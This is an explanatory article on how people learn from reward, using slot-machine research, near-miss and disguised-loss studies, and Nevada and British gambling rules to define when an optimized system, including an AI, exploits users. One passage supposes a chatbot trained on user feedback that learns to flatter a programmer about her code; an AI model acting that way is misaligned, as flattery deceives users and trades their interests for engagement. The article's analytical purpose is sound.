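# Detecting AI systems that exploit how people learn from reward, with lessons from slot machines

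## How people learn from reward, and what it means to exploit that

In reward learning, people change what they do based on the rewards their earlier actions brought. A child who finds biscuits in one cupboard goes back to that cupboard. An adult who gets quick replies from one colleague and none from another starts writing to the one who replies. Other animals learn the same way, and the process usually serves them well.

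Slot machines are the best-studied products built around reward learning. Psychologists have compared them with laboratory experiments since the 1950s. More recently, companies have begun to train AI systems on people's reactions, such as the time they spend scrolling through social media feeds or the ratings they give to chatbots' answers. Such a system could come to keep people using it in the same way that a slot machine does, even if nobody planned it. Detecting this requires an understanding of how people learn from reward, and a definition of exploitation narrow enough to exclude products that people use a lot because they are good.

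### Prediction errors

Much of the modern account rests on a single quantity, the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Write V for the reward that a person expects from an action, r for the reward that follows, and α for the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one outcome shifts the expectation. After each try the expectation changes like this:

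V ← V + α(r − V)

If a player expects 0.2 from a spin (V = 0.2) and α = 0.1, a win worth 1 produces an error of 0.8, and V rises by a tenth of that, to 0.28. A loss, worth 0, produces an error of −0.2 and lowers V to 0.18. The win moves V four times as far because it is more surprising. If the machine pays out on one spin in five, there are four losses for every win, so the changes cancel out and V hovers around 0.2, the true average.

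When an action always pays, V climbs towards 1 and the prediction error shrinks towards zero, so the reward is no longer surprising. On the one-in-five machine, even a player who knows the average perfectly still gets a prediction error on every spin.

The equation matches some recordings of brain activity. The review *Disordered gambling* describes neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys. At first the cells fired when fruit juice arrived. As the monkeys learned that a visual signal came before the juice, the cells began firing at the signal instead, and the juice, now fully expected, no longer set off a burst. Researchers also fit similar equations to people's choices. In *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, a study of gambling and cocaine use disorders, the fitted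 quantities include separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected.

### Schedules, and Skinner's comparison with gambling

A reinforcement schedule is the rule for which actions earn a reward and when. A café card that gives a free coffee after every ninth purchase is a fixed-ratio schedule, because the number of actions per reward never changes. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number varies unpredictably around an average. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that variable ratios produce more behaviour per reward, and that the behaviour lasts longer once the rewards stop. He called this schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems" in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022).

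Knapp (1997), in *Behaviorism and Public Policy*, collected Skinner's remarks on gambling. Skinner defined gambling by its schedule of reward, which gets people to hand over money for a reward too small to persuade them on any other terms. A man who cannot sell his car to one buyer for $3,000 may still sell it to 3,000 people at $1 a chance, provided those people have a history of "taking chances" that sometimes paid off. In Skinner's view, the total loss has little effect on what people do, because behaviour follows immediate consequences and people rarely see the running total.

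Someone can also deliberately create a person's history of rewards. In a satirical letter to the *New York Times* in 1977, Skinner proposed abolishing taxes by training schoolchildren to buy lottery tickets. Kindergarteners would pay a penny for a ticket with extremely favourable odds, and the odds would worsen each year until the students left school as lifelong lottery customers.

Strictly speaking, slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of winning whatever came before, rather than a variable-ratio schedule as laboratories build one. *Random-ratio schedules of reinforcement* (Haw, 2008) explains the difference. A variable-ratio schedule averaging 2.5 presses per win might consist of runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 presses in shuffled order. The chance of a win is then 0.25 on the first press after a reward, and rises to 0.33, 0.50 and finally 1.00 with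 each losing press. A player on such a machine would be right to think that a win was "due" and to raise the stake. On a random-ratio schedule with the same average, the chance is always 0.4 and a losing run can go on indefinitely, so the belief that a win is due is a mistake, known as the gambler's fallacy.

Random ratios also bunch wins together. Haw placed 856 bets on a machine in a gaming venue that paid about once in 2.56 presses. The first press after a win paid more than 35% of the time, compared with 25% under the matching variable ratio. It is unclear whether these differences affect how people play. The only published comparison that Haw found, with 20 students betting pretend money, showed no difference, but it could have detected only a very large one. Skinner knew about the distinction but used "variable-ratio" for both, and the term is still used loosely.

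### When the rewards stop

Extinction is the period after rewards stop, in which researchers measure how long a behaviour persists. The best-known result is that behaviour rewarded only some of the time often outlasts behaviour rewarded every time. The National Research Council's *Pathological Gambling* (1999) reports this pattern in animal and human studies and links it to gambling's appeal.

The simple update rule predicts the reverse. Suppose a person gives up once V falls below 0.05. With α = 0.1, each unrewarded try multiplies V by 0.9. Someone who had been rewarded for every press starts at V = 1 and quits after 29 unrewarded tries. A slot player who had been rewarded for one press in five starts at V = 0.2 and quits after 14, about half as many.

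The rule leaves out how hard it is to notice that anything has changed. On a working one-in-five machine, a given stretch of ten spins has about an 11% chance of containing no win, so ten losses in a row are only weak evidence that the machine has stopped paying out. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one explanation, which it credits to Gallistel and Gibbon and to Nevin, that behaviour weakens with the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. A person used to a reward on every press has missed five expected rewards after five presses, while a person used to a reward on one press in five takes 25 presses to miss the same number.

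*Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (Redish and colleagues, 2007) addresses another failure of the simple rule. An extinguished behaviour can return very quickly, so extinction cannot have erased the old value. The paper's model has two parts. One learns the value of each action in each situation through prediction errors, much as described above. The other sorts the cues the learner observes into situations. When rewards stop, the model can treat the period without reward as a new situation with its own low value, which leaves the old high value intact. Cues that resemble the old situation would then bring the old behaviour back.

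The same mechanism can explain why play persists after rewards stop. A learner who had been rewarded on every press would recognise within a few unrewarded presses that the situation had changed, and stop. A learner who had been rewarded on one press in five would notice nothing unusual, and would stop only as V slowly declined.

*Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of animal and computer models of gambling, applies the idea to people whose gambling problems began with a large win. On this account, their later losses do not cancel the expectation that the win created. The review also cites experiments that cast doubt on the strength of the big-win effect.

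The effect is well known, but the evidence from gamblers is limited. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational ones to stop responding after partial reinforcement, though the researchers who found this also called the evidence base sparse. Long exposure to gambling might make people slower to stop, or people who are already slow to stop might be the ones who become frequent gamblers.

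Extinction tests also have problems. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, used them to study near-misses, which are losing outcomes that look almost like wins. They warn that removing the rewards may change the setting enough for a cue to work differently than it did in training, roughly as the Redish model would predict. Most people also quit early while a few continue for much longer, so averages are hard to trust.

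### Wanting and liking

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) presents three decades of evidence for dividing reward into wanting, the pull to seek something, and liking, the pleasure of having it. The discussion so far has not separated the two.

Researchers began to distinguish wanting a reward from liking it after an experiment contradicted the idea that dopamine produces pleasure. That idea predicted that rats without dopamine would stop enjoying sugar. Berridge and co-workers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, and the rats never again ate or drank on their own. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as other rats do, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

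In people, wanting can exceed liking. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for saline. They insisted that both were placebo and that they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed at the same high level.

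Uncertainty seems to increase wanting in particular. Rats find a cue that predicts food half the time more attractive than one that predicts it every time. The same may be true of people playing slot machines, although Robinson and Berridge developed their theory for drugs and extended it to gambling only later, when brain imaging showed that gambling cues triggered strong reactions in compulsive gamblers. Their account of dopamine's role also differs from that of prediction-error models, but detecting exploitation doesn't require settling that ongoing debate. If wanting can grow while liking does not, how much people use something is poor evidence of how much they enjoy it.

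### A definition of exploitation

A product isn't exploitative just because it rewards people on a variable-ratio schedule. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 4*, Skinner wrote that the same schedule drives people who explore, invent, do research and compose music, and that others call the result dedication. He attributed his own long hours in the laboratory to it.

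As Knapp reconstructs his view, Skinner objected to gambling because it "commits a person to repetitious, stultifying behavior" and leaves the player with nothing except lost time. By contrast, an angler who catches no fish has at least been outdoors. Skinner wondered in his notebook whether this view made him a nineteenth-century prude. The worry was fair, because his test depends on an outsider's view of what leisure is for. The judgement belongs with the person whose behaviour it is, and someone who spends a budgeted evening on the slots and goes home happy has no obvious complaint.

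A system exploits a person's reward learning, then, when three conditions hold together:

- An optimizer selected the system's output because that output raises some behaviour.
- The output raises the behaviour through the person's reward learning.
- The person does more of it than they would endorse on reflection.

An optimizer is any process that selects outputs because they raise a measured score. Examples include a training algorithm and a design team that tests two versions of a game and keeps the one people play longer.

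Endorsement on reflection is the hardest of these to measure because people excuse their habits and can misreport them, as the cocaine users did when they believed they were pressing both buttons equally. Measuring it requires comparing what people say about their use with a log of it.

### Four test cases

A good novel nearly meets the definition but fails its last condition. The author ends chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and readers do learn that turning the page is rewarding. But a reader who finishes at two in the morning is usually glad as well as tired. If she came to resent a series of thrillers but kept buying them, it would be less clear that the series falls outside the definition.

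The same feature, chosen by the same optimizer, can help one user and exploit another. Suppose a language app counts consecutive days of practice, called a streak, and the company kept the feature because tests showed that it brought people back. Suppose also that the growing number works as a reward. The streak helps a learner who wants to speak Spanish but lacks the discipline to practice. It exploits another learner, who taps through one trivial exercise at five to midnight, learns nothing, and would be relieved to stop. A useful evaluation of a product therefore measures how many of its users it exploits, and by how much.

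Selection and reward learning are hardly in dispute for slot machines. Designers choose features that lengthen play, including celebrations of payouts smaller than the stake, and the wins arrive on a random-ratio schedule. But the reward may not be the money. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarises *Addiction by Design* (2012), Natasha Dow Schüll's study of machine gambling in Las Vegas. Many of the heavy players she describes wanted "the zone", a trance that shuts out the rest of life, and some disliked winning because it broke the rhythm. One woman spent four days in a casino trying to lose everything, found three nickels in her bedroom when she got home, and drove back to lose those too.

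It is hard to believe that she endorsed this, though plenty of players do endorse their play. According to a 1997 estimate that Knapp cites, 1.6% of American adults had had a serious gambling problem at some point in their lives, and another 3.9% had had a lesser one. Those figures cover all forms of gambling and include adults who never gamble, so they don't give a rate for slot players. They do suggest that a slot machine exploits some of its customers and entertains others.

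Suppose a programmer consults a chatbot every working day because its answers are usually right. She has learned to return through reward, and she wants to have this habit. If the developer trained the chatbot for correct answers and never for repeat visits, the selection condition fails too. Heavy use alone is therefore very weak evidence of exploitation. Her case would be different if training on user feedback had taught the chatbot to flatter, and she kept returning for praise of code that she would rather have had criticised.

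### Addiction, habit, persuasion and intent

Exploitation in this sense only partly overlaps with clinical addiction. The indicators of gambling disorder include failed attempts to stop, gambling more than intended and chasing losses. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* notes that most people who take part in potentially addictive activities never develop such problems. A feed that keeps each of a million users scrolling for twenty minutes a day longer than they want may meet all three conditions for exploitation even if none of them becomes clinically addicted.

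Addiction can also arise without an optimizer causing it. Robinson and Berridge describe people with Parkinson's disease who began to gamble, shop or eat compulsively after starting drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors. The drugs changed the patients' wanting, so casinos and shops didn't have to change anything.

Habit is repetition that no longer depends much on the outcome. Models of choice can separate it from reward learning. *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal* includes "stickiness" parameters, which measure how much a person tends to repeat a choice regardless of its last outcome. Exploitation may leave a habit behind, but a habit alone doesn't prove exploitation, because harmless routines such as brushing one's teeth also become habits.

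Persuasion can change a person's beliefs or values with a single message, and if the belief is false, correcting it should make the effect fade. Reward learning requires repeated consequences, and correct information may have little effect on it. For example, a slot machine player can recite the odds and still press the button again.

None of the three conditions depends on what the designer intended. An algorithm might decide when an app tells users that someone has liked their post. It tries immediate notices and unpredictable batches, and keeps whichever brings more people back. If the batches do, the algorithm has found something close to a variable-ratio schedule, although its code contains no concept of reward learning and the engineers may never have looked at the timing. People can also discover such schedules by trial and error, without any theory. Skinner remarked in 1953 that casino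 owners had long known how well they worked. Intent matters a great deal for blame, and perhaps for the law, but a test for exploitation that required it would miss this algorithm.

### Three questions for every case

The definition turns into three questions that one can put to a slot machine, a laboratory algorithm or a chatbot.

A system-side sign of exploitation is a pattern in the system's outputs, such as rewards timed to a user's predicted next choice.

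The evidence of how a system affects its users lies in what they do and report. One sign of exploitation would be that people keep using something they enjoy less and less.

People disagree sharply about whether optimizing a product causes addiction. The American Gaming Association has maintained that "the problem is not in the products they abuse, but within the individuals", while Schüll attributes addiction to the interaction between player and machine. Comparing heavy players with light ones cannot settle this, because the two groups may have differed before they started playing. To test whether optimization is the cause, researchers have to change the machine, or compare an AI system before and after its training, while the people stay the same.

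## Near-misses on slot machines and the rules on displayed outcomes

On a slot machine that pays for three cherries, two cherries and a lemon is a near-miss. In 1953 Skinner suggested that near-misses keep people playing, at no cost to the machine's owner. If he was right, near-misses meet two of the conditions for exploitation, because designers select them to raise play and they work through reward learning. Manufacturers certainly built machines that showed more near-misses than chance would produce, and regulators in Nevada and Britain banned some of the methods they used. The evidence that near-misses make people play longer is much weaker.

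### From a random number to a row of symbols

On a mechanical slot machine, the randomness came from the physical reels. If a reel had 22 stops and was equally likely to land on any of them, a player who knew the symbols could work out the odds.

A modern slot machine uses a random number generator, a program that keeps producing numbers even when nobody is playing. Pisklak and colleagues describe generators that run through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second. When the player presses the button, the machine takes whatever number has come up. According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technology Division Technical Policies* (2012), the software then converts the number into a usable value, maps it to symbols, checks whether the symbols win, and displays them. The result is therefore set before the reels stop. On some machines the player can press a button to stop the reels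 early, but this only makes them reach the selected position sooner.

In 1984 the engineer Inge Telnaes patented a way of mapping random numbers to reel stops that let manufacturers give each stop its own probability. Each visible reel has a longer "virtual reel", in effect a list of numbers that each point to a stop. A stop with six numbers comes up six times as often as a stop with one.

Suppose a slot machine has three reels, each with 22 visible stops and a virtual reel of 64 numbers. On each virtual reel, one number points to the jackpot symbol, six point to the blank above it, and six to the blank below it. The remaining 51 numbers cover the other 19 stops. The machine's window shows three stops on each reel, with the pay line across the middle. The table compares this machine with one whose 22 stops are equally likely.

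| Outcome | Equal stops | Weighted virtual reel |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol on the pay line, on one reel | 1 in 22 | 1 in 64 |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below the line, on one reel | 2 in 22 | 12 in 64 |
| Jackpot: all three symbols on the line | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 262,144 |
| Near-miss: all three symbols in the window, at least one off the line | 1 in 410 | 1 in 119 |

The weighted machine pays the jackpot about 25 times less often but shows this kind of near-miss more than three times as often. Anyone who judges the odds of a jackpot from the visible symbols will badly overestimate them.

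Harrigan and Dixon analyzed manufacturers' design documents and found that real slot machines, too, could produce near-misses much more often than chance would. Their analysis is cited in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review by Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017).

Regulators limited this practice without banning it. Under Nevada's 2012 policies, no reel symbol could have a weight of zero, so a manufacturer could not put a jackpot symbol on the reel that could never be selected. The non-winning symbols next to a top-award symbol could have at most 12 times its weight, the ratio in the example above. The testing company GLI (2026) records that it removed a similar 9:1 limit from an earlier edition of its standard because the limit held back one type of technology more than others. The reel-symbol section of the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical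 Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) contains no ratio, but it still requires any displayed symbol to be available for selection unless the game's mode or rules specify otherwise.

### The Universal case

In the late 1980s, the Japanese-owned company Universal went further than weighted reels. *A Tokyo-based slot machine distributor is under*, a 1988 notice in the Los Angeles Times, described 15,000 of Universal's video slots in Nevada that could show winning combinations on lines the player had not bet on. If someone put two coins into a five-line machine, two lines gave random results, but the program could place a jackpot on the other three. The player might well conclude that a bigger bet would have won.

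At a hearing on the case, witnesses testified that a computer put jackpot symbols on the pay line much more often than random selection would, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. The machines paid jackpots no more often than other machines did.

Universal's attorney, Frank Schreck, replied that all slot machines have some kind of near-miss, and that the action served only a leading competitor, International Game Technology (IGT). He had a point about the near-misses, since everyone at the hearing agreed that almost all machines mislead players to some degree. A three-reel machine has more winning symbols on its first two reels than on its third, so a spin often looks promising until the last reel stops. IGT's own counsel, Raymond Pike, admitted to "subliminal inducements" above and below the pay line, but added, "we haven't toyed with the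 pay line."

Ed Allen, who ran the regulator's electronic services division, said the pay line mattered because a sophisticated player should be able to count how often winning symbols land there over many spins and work out the odds of a jackpot. This works on the weighted machine in the table. The jackpot symbol lands on the line once in 64 spins on each reel, and 64 × 64 × 64 gives the true odds of 1 in 262,144. This method would fail on a machine like Universal's. If the symbol landed on the line once in ten spins on each reel, the player would expect a jackpot every 1,000 spins. But jackpots could be far rarer, because the computer could be adding the extra symbols only to losing spins.

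In 1989 the Nevada Gaming Commission voted four to one against Universal and gave the company until the end of the year to alter its machines. These made up nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 machines, and casinos could legally keep using the unaltered ones until then. The dissenting commissioner, Robert Peccole, saw Universal's computers as the future of the industry. He also objected that the Commission was declaring the machines basically illegal and then leaving them in front of the public for months. New Jersey also ruled that a computer should not dictate which symbols appear on the pay line.

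### What Nevada's rule banned and what it left legal

Nevada adopted Regulation 14, its rules for gaming devices, in the same year. Section 14.040 came to include a rule that closely fits the Universal dispute. After selecting the outcome of a game, a machine was not allowed to make a "variable secondary decision which affects the result shown to the player". A machine would break this rule if it selected a loss and then chose, from the possible losing combinations, one that looked close to a win.

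The rule left weighted virtual reels legal because they involve no second choice. The manufacturer sets the weighting beforehand, when it assigns numbers to stops. The machine then draws a random number and shows the stop assigned to it. The rule also allowed the jackpot symbols that Pike had described appearing above and below the pay line.

The Nevada Supreme Court's *Miles vs. International Game Technology* (2007) shows how literally Nevada read the rule. In 2001, the bottom portions of three jackpot symbols lined up on the pay line of Arthur Miles's machine, but the random number generator had not produced a winning combination. Miles argued that the display should count. The court held that the random numbers were the outcome and that the reels only represented it. An inaccurate display might violate the regulation, but it could not turn a loss into a win. On this reading, a near-miss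 on a weighted reel is accurate no matter how many numbers the manufacturer assigned to the blank beside the jackpot symbol.

Section 14.040 no longer contains the ban on secondary decisions. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2015) show the old sentence alongside new wording, and the Commission amended the section that September. The current *Regulation 14* (2026) requires machines to display the game outcome "in an accurate and non-misleading manner", with enough information for the player to reasonably understand it. Some of the old section's detail, including a statistical test of randomness, is now in the technical standards, so the ban's absence from the section doesn't by itself make secondary decisions legal.

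The new wording is broader and vaguer than the old, and a regulator could easily use it against a machine like Universal's. It might also cover weighted reels, since they mislead anyone who judges the odds by looking at the reels, but the section doesn't mention them. Only machines that imitate live gambling games must match the real probability of each symbol, and even they don't have to if they disclose the difference.

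The section also covers changes to the game. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14* (2025) struck out a rule that the odds could not change once a game had started, and the current section doesn't contain it. A machine still may not alter any of its functions based on its actual hold percentage, the share of stakes it has kept. But it may use facts about a player, such as how often that person gambles, to determine which games to offer. The technical standards require the machine to log each such use.

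The technical standards also cover a type of near-miss that doesn't involve reels. In some bonus rounds, the player picks one of several boxes, but the prize is the same whichever one they choose. The standards prohibit the game from then showing other prizes in the remaining boxes, because the player could not have won them.

### Britain's ban on adaptive games

Britain's equivalent for online gambling is *RTS 7*, part of the Gambling Commission's technical standards for remote operators. Requirement 7A makes operators show, with a high degree of confidence, that their results are random, for example through statistical tests. It also bans adaptive games (which it calls "compensated" games), which change the odds according to earlier payouts or takings.

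An adaptive game that had paid out more than planned might lower the chance of a win until its takings recovered. After a long losing run, it might raise the chance again. A player who thought a win was "due" could then be right. Nevada's rule on hold percentage blocks much the same behaviour. In Britain, bonus rounds with different odds remain legal if random events trigger them.

Under Requirement 7B, the software must use random numbers in the order it receives them and may not discard any for adaptive reasons. Without this rule, an operator could use a sound random number generator but keep drawing until it produced a number that suited them.

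Requirement 7C prohibits designs that mislead customers about the likelihood of a result, including "substituting losing events with near-miss losing events". Unlike Nevada's old rule, which described the forbidden mechanism, the British rule describes the deception itself. RTS 7 sets no numerical limit on near-misses that arise from a game's own probabilities, although its general ban on misleading designs could apply to heavily weighted reels. It also doesn't regulate the schedule of reward, so a game can satisfy every requirement and still pay out unpredictably, as slot machines always have.

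### Near-misses raise arousal and the urge to play

Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, 41 of which covered near-misses. One common measure was the skin conductance response, a change in sweating that indicates arousal. Near-misses were associated with large responses in 10 of 11 studies. Nine studies reported that near-misses affected players' motivation to start or continue playing.

*Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Larche and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential experiment by Clark and colleagues. Participants saw two reels with the same six symbols. Either the participant or the computer chose a symbol on the first reel, and then the second reel spun. Participants won if the two symbols matched. A near-miss occurred when the matching symbol stopped just before or just past the line. Participants found near-misses unpleasant, and more so when they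 had chosen the symbol themselves, yet those near-misses gave them the strongest urge to continue.

Other studies show a similar pattern. Barton and colleagues found nine studies of emotional responses, six of which reported that near-misses felt less rewarding than wins, or more unpleasant than other outcomes. If near-misses raise the urge to play without being enjoyable, they may be a case of wanting without liking. But experimenters measured this urge by asking people to rate it, not by recording how long they kept playing.

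Dixon and colleagues recruited 132 gamblers at a casino in Ontario and found that 16% held mistaken beliefs about near-misses. Players may take a near-miss as a sign of skill or that a win is coming.

The force with which players press the spin button and the pause before their next spin are more difficult to interpret. In an earlier study of 56 regular gamblers, people pressed harder after near-misses than after ordinary losses, which might indicate frustration, but they also pressed harder after big wins, which presumably did not frustrate them. Players usually pause after a win. In two small studies, students also paused longer after near-misses than after other losses. In two larger studies of frequent players, pauses after near-misses were not longer than after other losses, and in one study they were slightly shorter.

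### Do near-misses prolong play?

The simple learning rule doesn't predict that near-misses would encourage people to keep playing. A near-miss pays nothing, so r = 0 and the expected value of pressing the button falls by as much as after any other loss. To explain the effect, Skinner reasoned that a cue that often appears with a reward can become rewarding too, and a near-miss shows most of the symbols that accompany a jackpot.

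Later research found that a cue has to predict the reward, not just appear alongside it. On a slot machine, a near-miss gives no information about the next spin. The first two jackpot symbols do raise the chance of winning the current spin, but only until the last reel stops a moment later. Pisklak and colleagues doubt that such a short-lived signal could keep people playing.

Their review covers the experiments usually cited in favour of the effect. In the best known, by Kassinove and Schare, people played 50 spins for money on a four-reel simulator, with near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins depending on their group. In the extinction phase that followed, the experimenters removed both wins and near-misses and let people continue for as long as they liked. The 15%, 30% and 45% groups made an average of 5.88, 10.26 and 6.66 further responses, respectively.

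A few very persistent people may have produced much of the 30% group's large lead. The standard deviation in that group was 11.47, which is more than the average. Pisklak and colleagues calculate that if the scores had been symmetric around the average, about a quarter of them would have been below zero. For a normal distribution, the share would be nearer a fifth. Scores below zero were impossible, so the distribution must have been lopsided.

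Another problem with the design is that if near-misses reward play, removing them from the test phase takes away what should have kept people playing. When asked afterwards, the three groups were equally willing to come back and play.

Attempts to repeat the result have not settled on a pattern:

- Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments and found an effect of the near-miss rate in only one, where 66% worked best.
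- MacLin and colleagues tested recreational slot players, who continued longest at 45%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In an older study by Strickland and Grote, people who had seen more near-misses were more likely to choose to keep playing. Among those who did, however, the group that had seen more near-misses played no longer than the other group. Reid tried twice to repeat the study and found no significant effect either time.

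Côté and colleagues came closer to a proper test, because one of their groups kept seeing near-misses after the wins had stopped. That group played significantly longer than a group that saw neither. But the training phase had 48 spins, with 12 near-misses and 9 wins, and every win came directly after a near-miss, so the spin after a near-miss had a 75% chance of winning. This gave players a good reason to continue after a near-miss, which they would not have on a real machine.

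Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments, comparing near-misses with losing patterns that looked less like a win. Neither pigeons nor people showed the effect. This counts against Skinner's idea, but a third experiment weakens the evidence. In it, pigeons saw a reel symbol that predicted food. They clearly responded to the symbol, but it did not make them work longer once the food had stopped. If the test cannot detect an effect from a cue that predicts reward, it might also miss an effect from near-misses.

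Other evidence is consistent with the null results. In two studies, pigeons consistently preferred options without near-misses. Sundali and colleagues analysed casino records from 36 people playing electronic roulette and found no sign that near-misses increased how long people played or how many bets they placed. The sample was small and the game wasn't a slot machine, but the players were gambling in a casino and could leave when they liked.

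### A response is not a behaviour

In an experiment with rats, near-misses changed how the animals reacted to a result but made no measurable difference to how long they played. Winstanley and colleagues built a slot machine with two levers, one to start a round and one to collect food after a win. Pressing the collect lever after a loss brought a time-out, so the rats did best to press it only after a win. They pressed it more often after near-misses than after clear losses, as if they thought they might have won. But when the food stopped, rats that had been getting near-misses gave up on the starting lever just as quickly as rats that had not.

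Studies of people often measure only their reactions to near-misses. Dymond and colleagues found that near-misses activated brain regions that also respond to wins, and that this activity was related to people's scores on a gambling questionnaire. They called this "convincing evidence" that such responses help maintain problem gambling. But as Pisklak and colleagues point out, the study never tested whether near-misses changed how much anyone gambled.

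Researchers also still cite the weaker experiments as evidence that near-misses prolong gambling. Hultman, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Taq1A/C957T Polymorphic Variants and Autonomic Responsivity*, measured sweating and heart rate in 270 young adults on a simulated slot machine. Their introduction links near-misses to "prolonged gambling sessions" and cites Côté, Kassinove and Schare, and MacLin, although MacLin's difference was not significant. Their experiment could not test whether near-misses prolong play, because everyone played the same 60 spins.

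To learn how a feature affects behaviour, researchers should measure behaviour directly, for example by counting how many spins people make when they are free to stop. Ladouceur and Sévigny did this for the button that stops the reels early. Their players chose to play twice as many spins when they had the button, though they may not have played for twice as long, because the button also shortens each spin. To do the same for near-misses, researchers would have to change only how often they occur, keep the wins the same, and make sure that a near-miss never predicts what comes next.

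For now, near-misses clearly meet the first condition for exploitation on machines whose makers weighted the reels to keep people playing, but it is unproven whether they meet the second. Barton and colleagues think their review justifies Queensland's ban on deliberately designed near-misses, though arousal and urges alone are weak evidence of how much people gamble. Nevada's officials argued instead that players should be able to trust what the pay line showed them, and that argument holds even if near-misses never led anyone to play more.

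## Losses presented as wins, fast play and the British slot rules

A loss disguised as a win, unlike a near-miss, pays out something, but less than the player staked on the spin, and the machine still marks it with celebratory sights and sounds. Experiments show fairly clearly that these outcomes lead players to overestimate how often they win. In 2021 Britain banned these celebrations on online slots, along with several features that speed up play, and its Gambling Commission later tried to measure the effect of the changes.

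### Many bets on one spin

A traditional slot machine had one pay line, so players could easily tell whether they had won. On a modern video slot they can bet on many lines at once, some straight and some zigzag, and each line is a separate bet. Suppose a player bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, a total stake of 75. If one line pays 30 credits and the other 14 pay nothing, the player has lost 45 credits. The machine still joins up the winning symbols with a coloured line, counts up the 30 credits and plays a jingle, whereas it goes quiet after a complete loss. Barton and colleagues use the same stake and payout to illustrate a loss presented as a win.

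Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, obtained the design documents of a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania through a freedom of information request. They analysed all 259,440,000 possible outcomes:

| Lines played | Returned at least the stake | Loss disguised as a win | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
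| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

A player who bets on one line sees a celebration on about one spin in 20. With 15 lines, celebrations follow almost one spin in three, and more than half of them are for spins on which the player lost money.

What a player learns from this depends on what counts as the reward. If r = 1 only when a spin returns at least the stake, the expected value V of a 15-line spin settles around 0.14. If r = 1 for every celebration, V settles around 0.33, although the player receives the same money.

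Many players bet the minimum on the maximum number of lines, which researchers call the mini-max strategy. This makes celebrations more frequent without changing the share of stakes that the machine pays back. Game designers understood that "positive reinforcement hides loss", as Nathan Leland of the manufacturer Silicon Gaming told Schüll.

### Arousal after a disguised loss

Dixon and colleagues tested whether people react to these outcomes as wins. They recruited 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the previous year and gave each $200 to put into a real Lobstermania machine. The students bet $3.75 a spin across all 15 lines and played for two 15-minute sessions.

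Skin conductance data from 40 of the students showed similar responses to wins and disguised losses, both larger than the response to ordinary losses. The effect was modest, with the type of outcome accounting for about 8% of the variation after setting aside differences between people (η² = 0.078). Heart rate slowed noticeably only after real wins.

Later work on arousal is mixed too. Barton and colleagues found three studies that measured skin conductance after disguised losses, and one detected no effect.

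The pause before the next spin gives clearer evidence. *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants played 250 spins on a one-line game at 1 cent a spin and 250 on a multiline game at 20 cents. A 2-cent payout was a 1-cent profit on the first game and an 18-cent loss on the second, but players paused equally long after both.

### Remembered wins and actual wins

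Players also misremember their results. In *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games* (Jensen, Dixon and colleagues, 2013), 47 novices played 200 spins on a real slot machine and then estimated how often they had won. Those who had seen more disguised losses gave higher estimates. When the novices played again and described the outcomes aloud, most of them labelled disguised losses as wins.

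On a real machine, the number of real wins varies from player to player. *Winning While Losing on Multiline Slot Machine Games* (Jensen, 2011) avoided this variation by using simulated games with the same number of real wins and the same payback percentage. People still recalled winning more often on the game with more disguised losses.

Winning sounds help disguise losses as wins. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013), 96 slot players each played two blocks of 200 spins, one with winning sounds and one without. Each block contained 28 real wins and 28 losses disguised as wins. On average, the players thought they had won 36 times with sound and 33 times without it. Moderate-risk and problem gamblers gave higher estimates than the others. Of the 91 players who stated a preference, 66 preferred the block with sound. Five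 of those 66 said this was because they had won more in it, although they had not.

Researchers have also tried to expose the losses by changing their sounds. In *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015) divided 157 participants into three groups. The first heard the usual celebratory sounds. The second heard nothing after disguised losses, and its estimates of its wins were barely more accurate. The third heard a "raspberry" noise after every kind of loss and overestimated its wins significantly less.

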